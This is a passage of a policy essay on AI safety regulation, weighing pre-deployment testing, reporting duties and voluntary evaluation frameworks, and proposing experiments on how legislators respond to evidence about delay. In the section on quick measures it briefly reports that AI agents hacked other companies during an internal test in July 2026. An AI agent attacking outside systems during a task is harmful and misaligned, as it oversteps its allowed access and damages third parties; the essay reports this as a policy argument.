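Castro also thinks slowing AI could make it less safe, because more capable models give researchers better tools for finding software flaws and testing safeguards. This is a good reason to let defenders use new models early, but a weaker reason to release them widely, since the same abilities help attackers.

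Castro seems to support testing but not letting the government delay a release. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, Carvão reports that Castro warned that oversight before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". A supporter of a 30-day test could agree with nearly everything on Castro's list and still disagree with him about who decides when the testing is finished.

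In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone suggests safety measures that also serve goals officials already have. For example, using AI to speed up vaccine development would appeal to a government that wants growth and could also protect people from an AI-designed pathogen. She insists that the second benefit has to be genuine, and that advocates shouldn't present a safety policy under false pretences.

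### Do quick measures remove enough risk?

If people choose a measure because it takes no time, it may do little to reduce risk. Mary Flowers, a Democrat in the Illinois House, raised this objection to the hiring law, arguing that telling applicants about AI might not prevent racial discrimination and might give employers cover to use the software. Records and reports reduce risk only if someone reads them and can act on the findings.

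Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no one in the federal government or at the leading companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, and concludes that American testing has little influence over outcomes. Even an opponent of heavy regulation can find a voluntary system too weak. The Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026) argues that the administration's voluntary testing framework "won't reassure anyone" if it stays unpublished.

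A reporting duty also needs clear definitions, and without them a duty that seems quick to introduce can take years to start working. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for tying evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions to "severe risk" without defining the term. Researchers also do not agree on how to measure loss of control or the ability to help build weapons. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

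Testing only before release also misses harm that occurs during development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked other companies during an internal test, so a check at the point of release would have come too late. The comparison with drug testing fails here because an untested drug can't leave the laboratory by itself. Amodei (2026) goes further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention isn't enough unless capabilities also advance more slowly.

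Still, some quick measures remove risk. OpenAI believes that safeguards it already had would have prevented the July hack, and Anthropic's newer filters increase computing by only about 1 percent. If a measure causes no delay and costs little, it is worth adopting even if it removes only a little risk. But a legislature may pass it instead of something stronger and consider the matter settled. A light measure doesn't always have that effect, since Illinois added a reporting duty two years after its notice law.

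### What nobody has tested

No published study appears to have tested whether evidence about the size of a delay changes a legislator's vote on an AI safety measure. Schiff and Schiff measured clicks, Lee and Bergan measured opinions on other subjects, and Hjort and colleagues measured action on tax letters.

In a direct test, researchers would describe the same bill to two groups of legislators and tell only one group how long it would delay a developer. They should ask both groups separately about the expected delay, the expected reduction in risk, and support for the bill. Without separate answers, they couldn't tell why a legislator who changed his estimate of the delay kept his position. *What policymakers want* (2026) used conjoint experiments, which vary several features of a choice at once, to study how local government employees weigh evidence about a policy. It also tested different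 ways of presenting costs and effects. The same method could vary a bill's delay, its effect on risk, and whether it is compulsory, to find out which matters most to officials.

Finding enough legislators would be difficult. Researchers would need about 770 people in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in support from 50 to 60 percent. Jacobson and colleagues got 129 replies from more than 7,300 emails, and Congress has only 535 voting members. Researchers could instead send the evidence to a random half of a state's legislators before a real vote and compare the public voting records. This wouldn't require survey replies, but many legislators would never open the message, and those who did might discuss it with colleagues in the other half.

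The effect of a serious incident is just as uncertain. Whittlestone expects that a high-profile failure could revive political interest, and advises people to prepare laws in advance. The hacks of 2026 brought new calls for regulation. But nobody asked the same officials about delay before and after the hacks, so it isn't clear whether any of them stopped believing that safety measures slow AI, or still believed it but became more willing to accept the delay.
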